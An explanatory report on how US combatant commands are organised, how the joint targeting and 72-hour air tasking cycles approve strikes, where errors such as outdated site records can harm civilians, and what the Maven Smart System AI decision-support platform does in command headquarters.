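# US Combatant Commands, AI Analysis Tools and Accountability for Targeting Decisions

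## What is a combatant command, and how does it run an operation?

A combatant command is a US military headquarters that directs forces from several armed services, either in one region of the world or for one function such as transport or cyber operations. A four-star general or admiral, called the combatant commander, leads each of the eleven commands and answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force recruit, train and equip the troops that the commands use in operations, from routine patrols to war.

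These headquarters are also where AI software has come closest to decisions about whom and what to strike. Their staffs use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that gathers intelligence, helps find and rank targets, and matches targets to weapons. Central offices in the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and private suppliers largely buy, run and update the software. To determine who should answer for a strike that such software helped prepare, one must first know who was in command, over which forces, and by what authority. Congress has settled much of this in law.

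### The eleven commands

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, defines a unified combatant command as one with "broad, continuing missions" and forces from two or more military departments. The three departments are the Army, the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force (which includes the Space Force). Title 10 also allows for a "specified" command, whose forces normally come from a single department, but none has existed since Strategic Air Command closed in 1992.

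The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) counts eleven combatant commands. Seven are regional. The Pentagon divides the world by region and makes one command responsible for operations in each part, as U.S. Africa Command's *What is a Combatant Command?* (2025) explains. The other four each have a function instead of a region and work worldwide.

| Command | Kind | Responsible for | Headquarters |
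|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Command | Regional | Africa, except Egypt | Stuttgart, Germany |
| Central Command | Regional | The Middle East, Egypt, Central Asia and part of South Asia, including Iran | MacDill Air Force Base, Florida |
| European Command | Regional | Europe, including Russia and Turkey | Stuttgart, Germany |
| Northern Command | Regional | Defense of North America | Peterson Space Force Base, Colorado |
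| Pacific Command | Regional | The Pacific and Asia as far west as India | Camp H. M. Smith, Hawaii |
| Southern Command | Regional | Central and South America and the Caribbean | Doral, Florida |
| Space Command | Regional | Military operations in space | Peterson Space Force Base, Colorado |
| Cyber Command | Functional | Cyber operations and defense of military networks | Fort Meade, Maryland |
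| Special Operations Command | Functional | Preparing special operations forces and providing them to other commands | MacDill Air Force Base, Florida |
| Strategic Command | Functional | Nuclear forces and deterrence of strategic attack | Offutt Air Force Base, Nebraska |
| Transportation Command | Functional | Military transport by air, sea and land, and aerial refueling | Scott Air Force Base, Illinois |

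The commander of Northern Command also heads the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States shares with Canada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Northern Command. Strategic Command exists to deter "strategic attack," which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on that command defines to include a non-nuclear attack with grave enough consequences. President Trump's memorandum of December 2018 set up Space Command as a functional command, and the Pentagon later gave it a region of its own, which starts about 100 kilometers above sea level. Space Command is separate from the Space Force, an armed service that supplies people and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Space Command.

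The list is current for late 2026. U.S. Pacific Command (2026) announced on 16 June that it was dropping the name Indo-Pacific Command. Congress had written the longer name into law in 2018, so statutes and older documents still use it. The command covers the same area as before, from the western part of India to the Pacific coast of the United States, as Dawn's *Pentagon restores name of US Pacific Command, drops 'Indo'* (2026) notes. In December 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that senior officials were preparing a much larger change, which would place Central, European and Africa Commands under a new US International Command. The three remain separate, and the defense act for fiscal year 2026 limits the money available for merging regional commands. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported on 30 September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth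 also plans a twelfth command, for autonomous warfare, which is not due to exist until October 2027.

The President approves the Unified Command Plan, which gives each command its missions, its responsibilities and, where it has one, its region. By law, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must review the commands at least every two years and recommend changes. Congress must receive notice and a briefing within 60 days after the President creates a command or significantly revises one, except during hostilities or when they are imminent. In a January 2011 memorandum, President Obama approved the closing of Joint Forces Command and directed that the plan reflect it. President Trump approved a more recent revision in 2025, according to PRIA's *New Unified Command Plan Reshuffles U.S. Military Leadership Globally* (2025), a summary of the official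 notice.

*Form Follows Function*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticizes the plan's present command structure as slow and inefficient. It argues that the structure dates from a time when the US military was larger and threats stayed more neatly inside one region. A war with Iran is a fairly good test of that criticism, because much of what such a war needs lies outside Central Command's borders.

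### Who gives orders to whom

Under section 162 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the formal chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the combatant commander. The President may change this default, because the subsection that establishes it begins with "unless otherwise directed by the President".

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs is not in the chain of command. The Chairman is the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary, under section 151 of the U.S. Code (2023), and outranks every other officer in the armed forces, but section 152 bars the Chairman from exercising military command. The President may send communications to the combatant commanders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but neither step gives the Chairman any power to command. An order that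 reaches a combatant commander through the Chairman is still the order of the President or the Secretary.

Section 164 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code sets out the combatant commander's duties and powers. The commander must produce plans for the use of the armed forces, act to deter conflict, and command US forces as the Secretary directs and the President approves. To do this, the commander may direct all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics. The commander may also organize the forces within the command, set its chain of command, and assign functions to subordinate commanders. An officer normally needs the combatant commander's consent to join the command's staff or take a post directly under the commander, who may also suspend subordinates from duty and convene courts-martial.

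The commander is responsible to the President and the Secretary for how the command performs its missions. Under the statute, a commander who thinks this authority over assigned forces is too weak to command effectively must promptly tell the Secretary. This provision does not mention software or the central agencies that supply data and tools to the headquarters but are not part of it.

Congress also has some oversight of the top of this chain of command. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the administration to notify Congress when it removes a combatant commander and explain why, according to the summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025).

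### Why the services do not run the wars

The split between those who prepare forces and those who use them developed slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the Department of Defense, Congress created what became the department with the National Security Act of 1947, when President Truman and others thought that poor integration had hampered the military in the Second World War. The services nonetheless kept much of their control over operations for decades. After the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and the muddled invasion of Grenada in 1983, critics in Congress argued that the services still fought alongside one another more than as a single force.

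Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which wrote into law the chain of command and the commanders' powers described above. The service chiefs, such as the Chief of Staff of the Army, do not direct campaigns. Their departments assign forces to the combatant commands as the Secretary of Defense directs, and continue to pay, train, equip and support those forces. A combatant commander must have the "joint specialty", a qualification in working across the services, and must have completed a full tour in a joint post as a general or admiral, unless the President waives the requirement.

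According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to European Command, the individual services also typically pay for the personnel and operations of the joint force, though the law provides for a separate budget proposal for certain activities of the commands, such as joint exercises and selected operations. Even the commands' headquarters depend on a service for funding. The Army supports European Command's headquarters and asked for $510.9 million to do so in fiscal 2027, up 27 percent from the year before. The main partial exception is Special Operations Command, which has its own authority to develop and buy equipment.

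A combatant commander has wide authority over what forces do but fairly little over the equipment bought for them. The statute also lets the Secretary assign support for a command's forces to other parts of the department, including defense agencies. A commander may therefore be answerable for operations that depend on equipment that others chose, tested and maintain.

### Kinds of authority over forces

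Military doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces operate, defines several levels of authority. The broadest is combatant command authority, which section 164 gives only to combatant commanders, who cannot delegate it. It covers operations, training, logistics and, as far as the mission requires, administration and discipline.

Combatant commanders can delegate part of their authority, called operational control, to subordinate commanders. An officer with operational control of a unit can organize it into a larger force, give it tasks and objectives, and direct it throughout a mission, but has no general authority over its logistics, administration, discipline or internal organization. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed direction of movements and maneuvers for a given task. The unit's parent service keeps administrative control, which includes pay, equipment and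 individual training.

One aircraft can be subject to several of these at once. Suppose a Navy strike fighter is flying from a carrier in the Arabian Sea. The Navy trained the pilot and maintains the aircraft. The admiral in charge of naval forces in the region has operational control of the carrier and its air wing. When the jet flies as part of a wider bombing campaign, the air commander for the whole operation takes tactical control, and that commander's staff decides when the jet takes off and what it should hit. An investigator asking why a bomb fell on a particular building would therefore look to the air commander's staff, but would look to the Navy to find out whether the pilot was properly trained.

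Combatant commanders work mainly through subordinate headquarters. A component command brings together the forces of one service. Central Command, for example, has Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine and Space Force components, along with one for special operations. A component can serve more than one combatant command. The Army's Western Hemisphere Command, activated at Fort Bragg on 5 December 2025, is the senior Army headquarters for both Northern and Southern Commands (U.S. Army, *US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony*, 2025).

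With the approval of the Secretary of Defense, a commander may also set up a sub-unified command, a lasting joint headquarters for part of the mission (DefenseScoop, 2026). US Forces Korea, under Pacific Command, is one. For a particular task, the command usually forms a joint task force, which places units from several services under one commander. In August 2026 Southern Command announced Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere and folded into it Operation Southern Spear, the campaign of strikes on alleged drug boats. According to Peralta (2026), in *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere*, the practical effect is to unify command of the different parts of the military and make it easier to coordinate with partner countries. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel whom Peralta interviewed, saw the new task force as an organizational change rather than a sign of coming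 war.

Many operations need help from forces that the commander in charge does not control. For these operations, the Secretary of Defense names one command as supported and others as supporting. The supported commander has the main responsibility for the mission and specifies what help the mission needs, where and when, and in what order of priority. The supporting commander decides which forces to use and how, and keeps command of them. If the supporting command can't provide the help, or needs the resources more urgently elsewhere, its commander says so and the Secretary decides.

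Whether a command is supported or supporting depends on the operation. Transportation Command usually supports other commands but can be the supported command for a worldwide movement of forces. Central Command leads in a war with Iran but might send ships and air defenses to Pacific Command in a war over Taiwan.

### From guidance to a plan

The military plans for possible wars long before anyone orders one. The President sets broad aims in a national security strategy, and the Secretary of Defense turns them into a defense strategy, most recently in January 2026. The Secretary also prepares more specific guidance, which the President approves, on which contingencies the military should plan for. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then issues a Joint Strategic Campaign Plan, which assigns specific planning tasks to each combatant commander.

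The commands respond with two kinds of plan. A campaign plan covers what a command does every day to shape its region or carry out its function, such as exercising with allies, patrolling, and positioning troops and supplies. A contingency plan covers an event that may never happen, such as an invasion of an ally or the closing of a strait. In doctrine, contingency plans are branches of the campaign plan, because the bases, agreements and stockpiles a command has before a crisis determine what it can do in the first week.

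Contingency plans differ greatly in detail. Some are little more than the commander's estimate of the situation, with a few possible responses. The most detailed are full operation plans, which have annexes on everything from intelligence to medical care and a timetable that lists which units must reach which ports and airfields on which day. A full plan takes a lot of staff work to write and goes out of date.

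Staffs write these plans using the joint planning process, which has seven steps. Suppose the guidance tells Central Command to prepare to keep the Strait of Hormuz open against Iranian attack. In the first step, initiation, the staff collects the guidance and works out how much time it has. In the second, mission analysis, it identifies which tasks the guidance states and which it implies, what the staff knows about Iranian mines and missiles, and what it has to assume. A whole plan can depend on one assumption, such as that a Gulf state will allow the use of its airfields, so the staff must write each assumption down and keep checking it.

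Next the planners draw up several courses of action. One might escort tankers through the strait, and another might destroy the missile sites along the coast before any tanker moves. Each has to be feasible with the available forces, worth the expected losses and risk, and significantly different from the others. The staff then plays out each course move by move against an officer playing Iran, and notes where it fails and where the commander would face a decision. The staff compares the results against criteria such as speed, risk to civilians and demand for scarce munitions, and recommends one course. The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The staff writes the full plan or order only after that decision.

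Civilian officials review major plans while they are still being developed. The commander periodically presents assumptions and options to the Secretary of Defense or senior policy officials, who may find an assumption politically unrealistic or ask for an option the planners left out. These reviews are the main opportunity for elected and appointed officials to shape how a war would be fought, because there is much less time to debate assumptions once it has started.

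### From a plan to an order

In a crisis, the commands plan the same way but faster, adapting an existing plan if there is a good one. The Chairman uses a warning order to tell the commander to start developing options. A planning order or an alert order may follow as the options narrow and the President or the Secretary settles on a course of action. Other orders put units on notice or start moving them. The execute order, issued on the authority of the President or the Secretary, begins the operation. It normally states the mission, the timing, the supported and supporting commands, the forces available and the limits on what they may do.

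Each command has some forces assigned to it on a standing basis. Its contingency plans also count on other forces that Washington has told the planners they may assume will be available, but those units are not yet in the region. When a commander needs more than the assigned forces, the command submits a request. The Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, checks the request, the services and other force providers propose units, and the Secretary of Defense decides. Section 162 allows only the Secretary to transfer an assigned force from one combatant command to another, following procedures that the President has approved. Every transfer leaves one command with fewer forces. For example, a carrier that sails to the Middle East leaves a gap in the Pacific, and the Secretary, rather than either commander, weighs one region's needs against the other's.

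When the execute order arrives, the combatant commander's staff turns it into an operation order for the components and task forces. The staff then amends that order, often daily, with fragmentary orders that contain only the changes.

The staff has numbered directorates, each labeled J for "joint," including J-2 for intelligence, J-3 for operations, J-4 for logistics and J-5 for plans. The National Defense University's *Why We Fight Jointly* (2026), a set of teaching slides for senior enlisted leaders, lists directorates up to J-9, which handles partnership with other government agencies. The slides also show that a command's senior leaders can include civilians, such as a deputy commander from the State Department in Africa Command.

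In wartime, these people coordinate their work through a fixed schedule that the military calls the battle rhythm. A typical day might begin with the night shift handing over to the day shift, followed by an update for the commander on what happened overnight, what the enemy is doing and which supplies are running low. Working groups then meet on single subjects, such as intelligence collection, munitions or targets. They prepare recommendations for boards of more senior officers, who decide or pass the question to the commander. By evening the staff has drafted the next orders. The approval of individual targets follows its own procedure within this schedule.

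A command's staff always work on several days of air operations at once. Planning for each day conventionally starts about three days ahead with the commander's priorities. Staff then choose targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, and write the order that tells each crew what to do. While pilots fly today's missions, one group of officers is finishing tomorrow's order and another is choosing targets for the day after. Each meeting has a deadline because the next one depends on its results. The schedule therefore determines, as much as any rule does, how long an officer has to look at a recommendation before it must move on, and software that prepares recommendations faster can change the work of everyone who handles them later.

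### Operation Epic Fury

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Central Command, whose region includes Iran, led the campaign as the supported command under Admiral Brad Cooper, its commander since August 2025. The other commands' standing missions are public, but exactly how the commands divided the work in this campaign is harder to establish, because the military normally keeps execute orders secret. The supporting roles described below are therefore inferred from law and doctrine rather than from records of the campaign.

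The line of authority is the most certain part of this account. Unless President Trump directed otherwise, his orders passed through Hegseth to Cooper. General Dan Caine, as Chairman, could advise Trump and Hegseth and transmit the orders, but he had no command authority. Cooper would have directed the fighting through his component commanders, with the air component organizing most of the air strikes. He could have delegated operational control to those commanders, but not the overall authority the law gives a combatant commander.

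The campaign would depend on Transportation Command to move bombs, interceptor missiles and spare parts across an ocean and to refuel aircraft in the air on long flights. In a supporting role, the command chooses the aircraft, ships and routes, while Central Command decides what it needs first. Some tanker aircraft stay with Transportation Command and fly in support, while others pass to Central Command's operational control for the length of the campaign.

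Space Command would provide satellite communications, navigation signals and warning of missile launches, which satellites detect by their heat. The warning matters to an air-defense crew in the Gulf with only minutes to react. The satellites serve the whole world, which is a good reason not to put them under a regional commander, even in an urgent war.

European Command's role comes from geography. Its region holds airfields, ports and supply depots on the way from the United States to the Middle East, and its commander deals with the host governments that must permit the flights. A destroyer ordinarily comes under Central Command when it passes from the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal, but it can remain under European Command if it stays in the eastern Mediterranean and shoots down missiles from there in support of Central Command's campaign.

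Cyber Command's missions include supporting other military commanders with cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on that command, so the statutory and doctrinal case for its involvement is strong. If it attacked an Iranian air-defense network, Cooper's staff would specify which network had to fail and when. Cyber Command would choose the means and keep control of its own operators. If the attack spread to a nearby hospital's computers, Cooper could be questioned about the choice of target and the timing, and the head of Cyber Command about the method.

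## How does a place become a target, and who approves the strike?

A combatant command's staff study possible targets in their region long before anyone orders a strike. They share the work with intelligence agencies and the units that would carry out the attack, under a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases, which often overlap. Commanders must follow this guidance unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else.

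| Phase | Who does the work | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander, with planners and intelligence staff | Targeting guidance, including priorities, permitted actions and any delegated powers |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts and targeting staff at the command, its components and national agencies | A folder on each target, and the target lists |
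| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and collateral damage analysts | Weapon options, with estimates of their effects |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander and the components' planners | An approved target list, and orders to units |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | The attacking units and the operations centers that direct them | Mission plans, engagement orders and mission reports |
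| 6. Combat assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Reports on damage, weapon performance and civilian harm, with advice on attacking again |

An invented example shows where an error can enter this process and who could catch it. In 2012 an analyst records a naval warehouse in a foreign port and draws its outline around two buildings in one fenced yard. Five years later the navy gives up the smaller building, which becomes a clinic with its own gate. The navy still stores mines in the larger one. The warehouse is a lawful target and the clinic is not, but the record still lists them as one site.

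### From a database record to a target folder

The commander's guidance determines what the staff look for. If the aim is to stop the enemy from mining a strait, analysts study everything that mine-laying depends on, such as boats, crews, radio links and the depots or warehouses that hold the mines. They assess how much each part matters and how quickly the enemy could replace it.

Much of what the staff know about such a site comes from a record that someone else wrote in the Modernized Integrated Database. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff named this database as the Pentagon's authoritative store of intelligence on foreign facilities, forces and equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and other analytic centers maintain its records, and each site keeps the same identifying number through the later steps.

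Routine upkeep of the record is the first chance to catch the error, because an analyst who compared the old outline with a recent satellite image would see the new fence and gate. *Joint Publication 3-60* calls for continuous updating of the intelligence behind targets but sets no deadline for reviewing old records. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), upkeep follows national intelligence priorities, and a command can't count on detailed records for lower-priority countries. Even in a high-priority country, the record for one warehouse among thousands of sites may go unreviewed for a long time.

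After nominating the warehouse, the command's staff open an electronic target folder of intelligence, plans and legal information on the site. They develop the target in three stages (basic, intermediate and advanced), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) lists what each stage requires for five types of target. The manual warns in bold type that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

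The folder draws on the same database, so it can contain the old outline. A specialist then studies images of the yard to choose aimpoints, the exact coordinates where weapons should hit, which gives a second chance to catch the error. If the specialist trusts the outline and picks one aimpoint for each building, a bomb will be aimed at the clinic.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, interprets *Joint Publication 3-60* as requiring current data and a review of all sources. The paragraph it cites makes the narrower point that a building's legal status depends on the circumstances at the time, so a school occupied by enemy troops can become a military objective and may stop being one when they leave. This implies that somebody should check the building's present use, but the paragraph doesn't specify who, when or with what evidence.

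### Vetting, validation and the no-strike list

In vetting, agencies outside the command check whether a site has the function recorded in its target folder. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate leads the process, with participants including the DIA, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the CIA. An NGA imagery analyst who had never seen the folder might well notice a row of ambulances outside a site listed as a naval store and question the listing.

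But vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks analysts may have misidentified, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander and are meant to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Limiting vetting this way is sensible when analysts are scarce, but it works badly for the warehouse, because the record describes an ordinary military store and gives nobody an obvious reason to ask for a second opinion.

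In validation, a board or similar body normally decides whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when and how US forces may use force). An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Mines in a warehouse easily meet that test. Board members could catch the error by asking what each building is used for now, but if they rely on the folder, they will validate the whole yard.

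A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if the commander has attached conditions, such as a ban on a certain weapon. A separate no-strike list names places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the combatant commander for the region approves the no-strike list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. One DIA division keeps the data on schools, religious sites and cultural sites, and the agency's National Center for Medical Intelligence keeps the data on medical facilities.

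This division of labor gives the clinic some protection. Medical analysts may have recorded it without ever seeing the warehouse file, and a targeting officer who compared the two locations would find the conflict. The comparison fails if nobody has recorded the clinic, and it can also fail if officers use an old copy of a list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes staffs that coordinate targets in spreadsheets and slides and struggle to keep the versions at different headquarters consistent. If one office moves a site to the no-strike list, another may still list it as a target.

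The clinic's legal protection does not depend on the list. A listed place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but commanders must have it removed from the list before they can lawfully authorize a strike on it.

### Estimating the harm to civilians

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapons would destroy the target, how many they would need and what else those weapons would damage. The last of these tasks is collateral damage estimation. Analysts start from tables that give a distance, the collateral effects radius, within which a particular weapon is likely to harm people or buildings. The 2015 instruction names five levels of analysis:

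1. Initial analysis, a first look at the target and its surroundings.
2. General analysis for precision-guided weapons.
3. Weaponeering analysis, which considers particular weapons more closely.
4. Refined analysis, which considers ways to reduce the harm, such as different fuze settings.
5. Casualty analysis, which uses population density tables to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

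An analyst generally moves to the next level only when the simpler analysis cannot rule out significant harm. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that analysts qualify in five days, with 12 hours of practical exercises. The syllabus cites a newer edition of the instruction, from July 2024.

If the analyst knows about the clinic, the method works as intended. The clinic lies well within the radius of a large bomb, so the analyst may recommend a smaller one, or a strike at night when the clinic is closed. But if the record counts the clinic as part of the target, the analyst estimates the harm to the buildings around the yard and leaves out the patients in the clinic. The analyst might still notice the clinic on an image, but the method does not rely on this. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff rewrote the method's first question to reflect that identifying the target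 is not primarily the damage analyst's job.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to use images no more than 90 days old for these estimates, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Any image from the past few years would show the clinic's gate. But the rule did not require anyone to review the database record.

A high estimate of collateral damage can move the decision to a more senior officer. Each command has criteria for sensitive targets, and if the estimate exceeds them, the command must refer the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Commanders can set lower thresholds for their subordinates. The figures are normally secret.

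The military used to express one such threshold as a number of expected civilian deaths, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which it dropped from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from weapons and strikes. *Joint Publication 3-60* also rules out deciding on a strike, or referring it upward, based on casualty estimates alone. Both views have some merit, since a fixed number is crude but hard to overlook.

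Neither approach helps if the estimate leaves out the clinic. The strike on the warehouse then looks safer than it is, so a more junior commander may decide on it without the senior review that an accurate estimate would have triggered.

### Who can approve the strike

By the end of the second phase, the components have nominated validated targets for a set period, usually a day, and the air component has normally combined them into one ranked draft list. In the fourth phase the joint force commander, who may be the combatant commander or the head of a task force, approves, changes or rejects the draft. A coordination board, often chaired by the deputy commander or the head of operations, usually reviews it first. Intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if a long time has passed since validation. Someone could also ask how old the warehouse's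 record is, but a board with hundreds of targets to review is unlikely to spend long on one that nobody has questioned.

Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike on a given target, and putting a target on the list does not determine who holds that power. The President and the Secretary of Defense can keep it for some targets and leave others to the combatant commander, who can delegate it further. The delegation normally has limits, such as the kind of target, the area or the expected harm to civilians. For example, an air component commander might be allowed to approve a strike on an isolated warehouse but have to ask the combatant commander about a strike that would probably kill patients in a building next door.

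Delegation saves time, and the officer closest to the operation often has the best information. For targets that may soon disappear, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving authority to the command post that knows most about the situation and can talk directly to the crew. But delegation also means that fewer people outside the operation examine the decision before the attack.

Military lawyers advise commanders throughout. The staff judge advocate (the command's senior lawyer) or a representative must be immediately available and reviews the choice of targets and forces for compliance with the law. The lawyer can object, and a prudent commander will listen, but the commander decides. A lawyer who asked for a recent image of the yard could catch the error. But as Just Security points out, a legal review that relies on an outdated classification would not reveal the underlying mistake.

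Since 2025, approval has apparently moved down the ranks. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports for ProPublica that the Trump administration lowered the authorization level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. The orders are normally secret, so it is hard to establish which ranks gained the power and for which targets. The change may not have affected every strike in the war with Iran.

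Allam also reports that the administration ended a Pentagon program on civilian harm in 2025. The program, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. A team doing that work around the port would have had a good chance of finding the clinic, regardless of what was in the warehouse record.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

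A site can spend years in the targeting cycle, but before aircraft attack it, it must also pass through the air tasking cycle, which has fixed deadlines. The air component runs this cycle to plan each day of flying. The standard timetable follows.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | Work | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander sets priorities for the day | Air operations directive |
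| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | Staff merge and rank the components' nominations | Prioritized target list |
| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refueling tankers | Master air attack plan |
| 4. Producing the orders | 18 to 12 | Staff add call signs, radio frequencies, refueling times and airspace rules | Air tasking order |
| 5. Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | Crews fly, and the operations center redirects them as needed | Flights and mission reports |
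| 6. Assessment | During and after the flying | Analysts compare results with aims | Damage assessments |

The units use much of the last 12 hours to plan their own missions. Because the daily cycles overlap, at least five air tasking orders are usually at different stages at once.

The third stage is the most complicated. A bomb that can break a reinforced roof may fit only certain aircraft, which may need escorts, jamming support and a tanker at the right place and time. Moving one aircraft to a new target can disrupt the plans for many others, so staff lock the target list 36 hours before flights begin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace this timetable back to the Vietnam War. One of them repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, get frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent.

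AI tools are meant to shorten this timetable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software like that used by parcel companies could assign aircraft to targets in minutes, which might cut a task of 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including human review. They would still leave the choice of weapons to experienced people. They also warn that commanders who see software move information so quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time sound judgment requires. Part of the 72 hours is clerical work that could be cut without loss, but the delay also gives people time to look at a new image of the yard or answer a lawyer's question. With a shorter cycle, these checks would be protected only if commanders set aside time for them.

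### The day of the strike

When the order reaches the attacking unit, its planners study the target in detail, with access to the folder and the reasoning behind the choice. They should check that the target still matters, that its location is accurate and that it is still correctly identified. These planners did not build the folder, and they may have newer images. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer a lawful military objective, US forces must cancel or suspend the attack, even if a general has approved it.

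How late someone can call off a strike depends on the weapon. A pilot over the port, or an operator watching drone video, might see patients in the yard and hold fire. A cruise missile has no crew to see them, so the last useful human check may come before launch.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage, how the weapons performed and the harm to civilians, and may recommend another attack. If the first bomb hits the clinic and the second is due later, a prompt assessment could still prevent the second strike. It should also lead someone to correct the record so that the clinic does not return to the target list.

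### Targets found during operations

The warehouse goes through deliberate targeting, in which staff plan the attack in advance, with or without a fixed time. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up too late for the current plan, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter or a known site that suddenly becomes urgent. Staff also use the steps of dynamic targeting to carry out planned attacks that have no fixed time.

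Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators detect something, establish what and where it is, and keep watching it. The staff then validate it as a target, check the no-strike list and other restrictions, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The unit attacks and reports what happened. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process.

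The same legal rules and general standards apply to dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the staff may know less about them before an attack. One advantage of dynamic targeting is that somebody is usually watching the target when it is attacked. A crew following a launcher has current evidence of what it is, while the file on a warehouse may be fuller but years out of date.

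Dynamic targeting cannot replace deliberate targeting, which is slower. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, commanders hold back only a few aircraft for dynamic targeting, so it could not handle dozens of planned targets that became urgent at the same time. An air campaign against many fixed sites therefore depends heavily on deliberate targeting, and on records that analysts may have written long before the war.

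## What do the AI tools in a command headquarters do?

The Maven Smart System puts much of the targeting work that staff once did on eight or nine computer systems on one screen. Every combatant command uses its digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, about twice as many as in January.

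The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find vehicles and people in drone video. Cameras were recording far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate from the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

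### The six functions of a decision-support system

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it gathers information and recommends options but leaves the decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no agreed definition of the term, so they list six functions that such a system must perform.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of data and links them in a store that it keeps up to date | Sensor reports, images, weather and supply records |
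| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's job | For an air defender, the approaching threats and the units that could intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and rearrange the steps of their work | A watch officer's dashboard |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Formatting and sending a fire order |
| Share | Gives other authorized users the same information, filtered by what they may see | A version of a report for an ally |
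| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype it | A link to the Army's artillery control system |

Much of this is ordinary database and workflow software, and the Pentagon was slow to learn its importance. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), described this at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to *Multi-Domain AI*, Flecto's transcript of the talk, the Maven team first assumed that good image-recognition models would be enough. During exercises with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the team found an operations center that still ran on whiteboards and slides, so the models sped up one person's job but not the rest of the process.

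### One map from many feeds

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The platform can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence.

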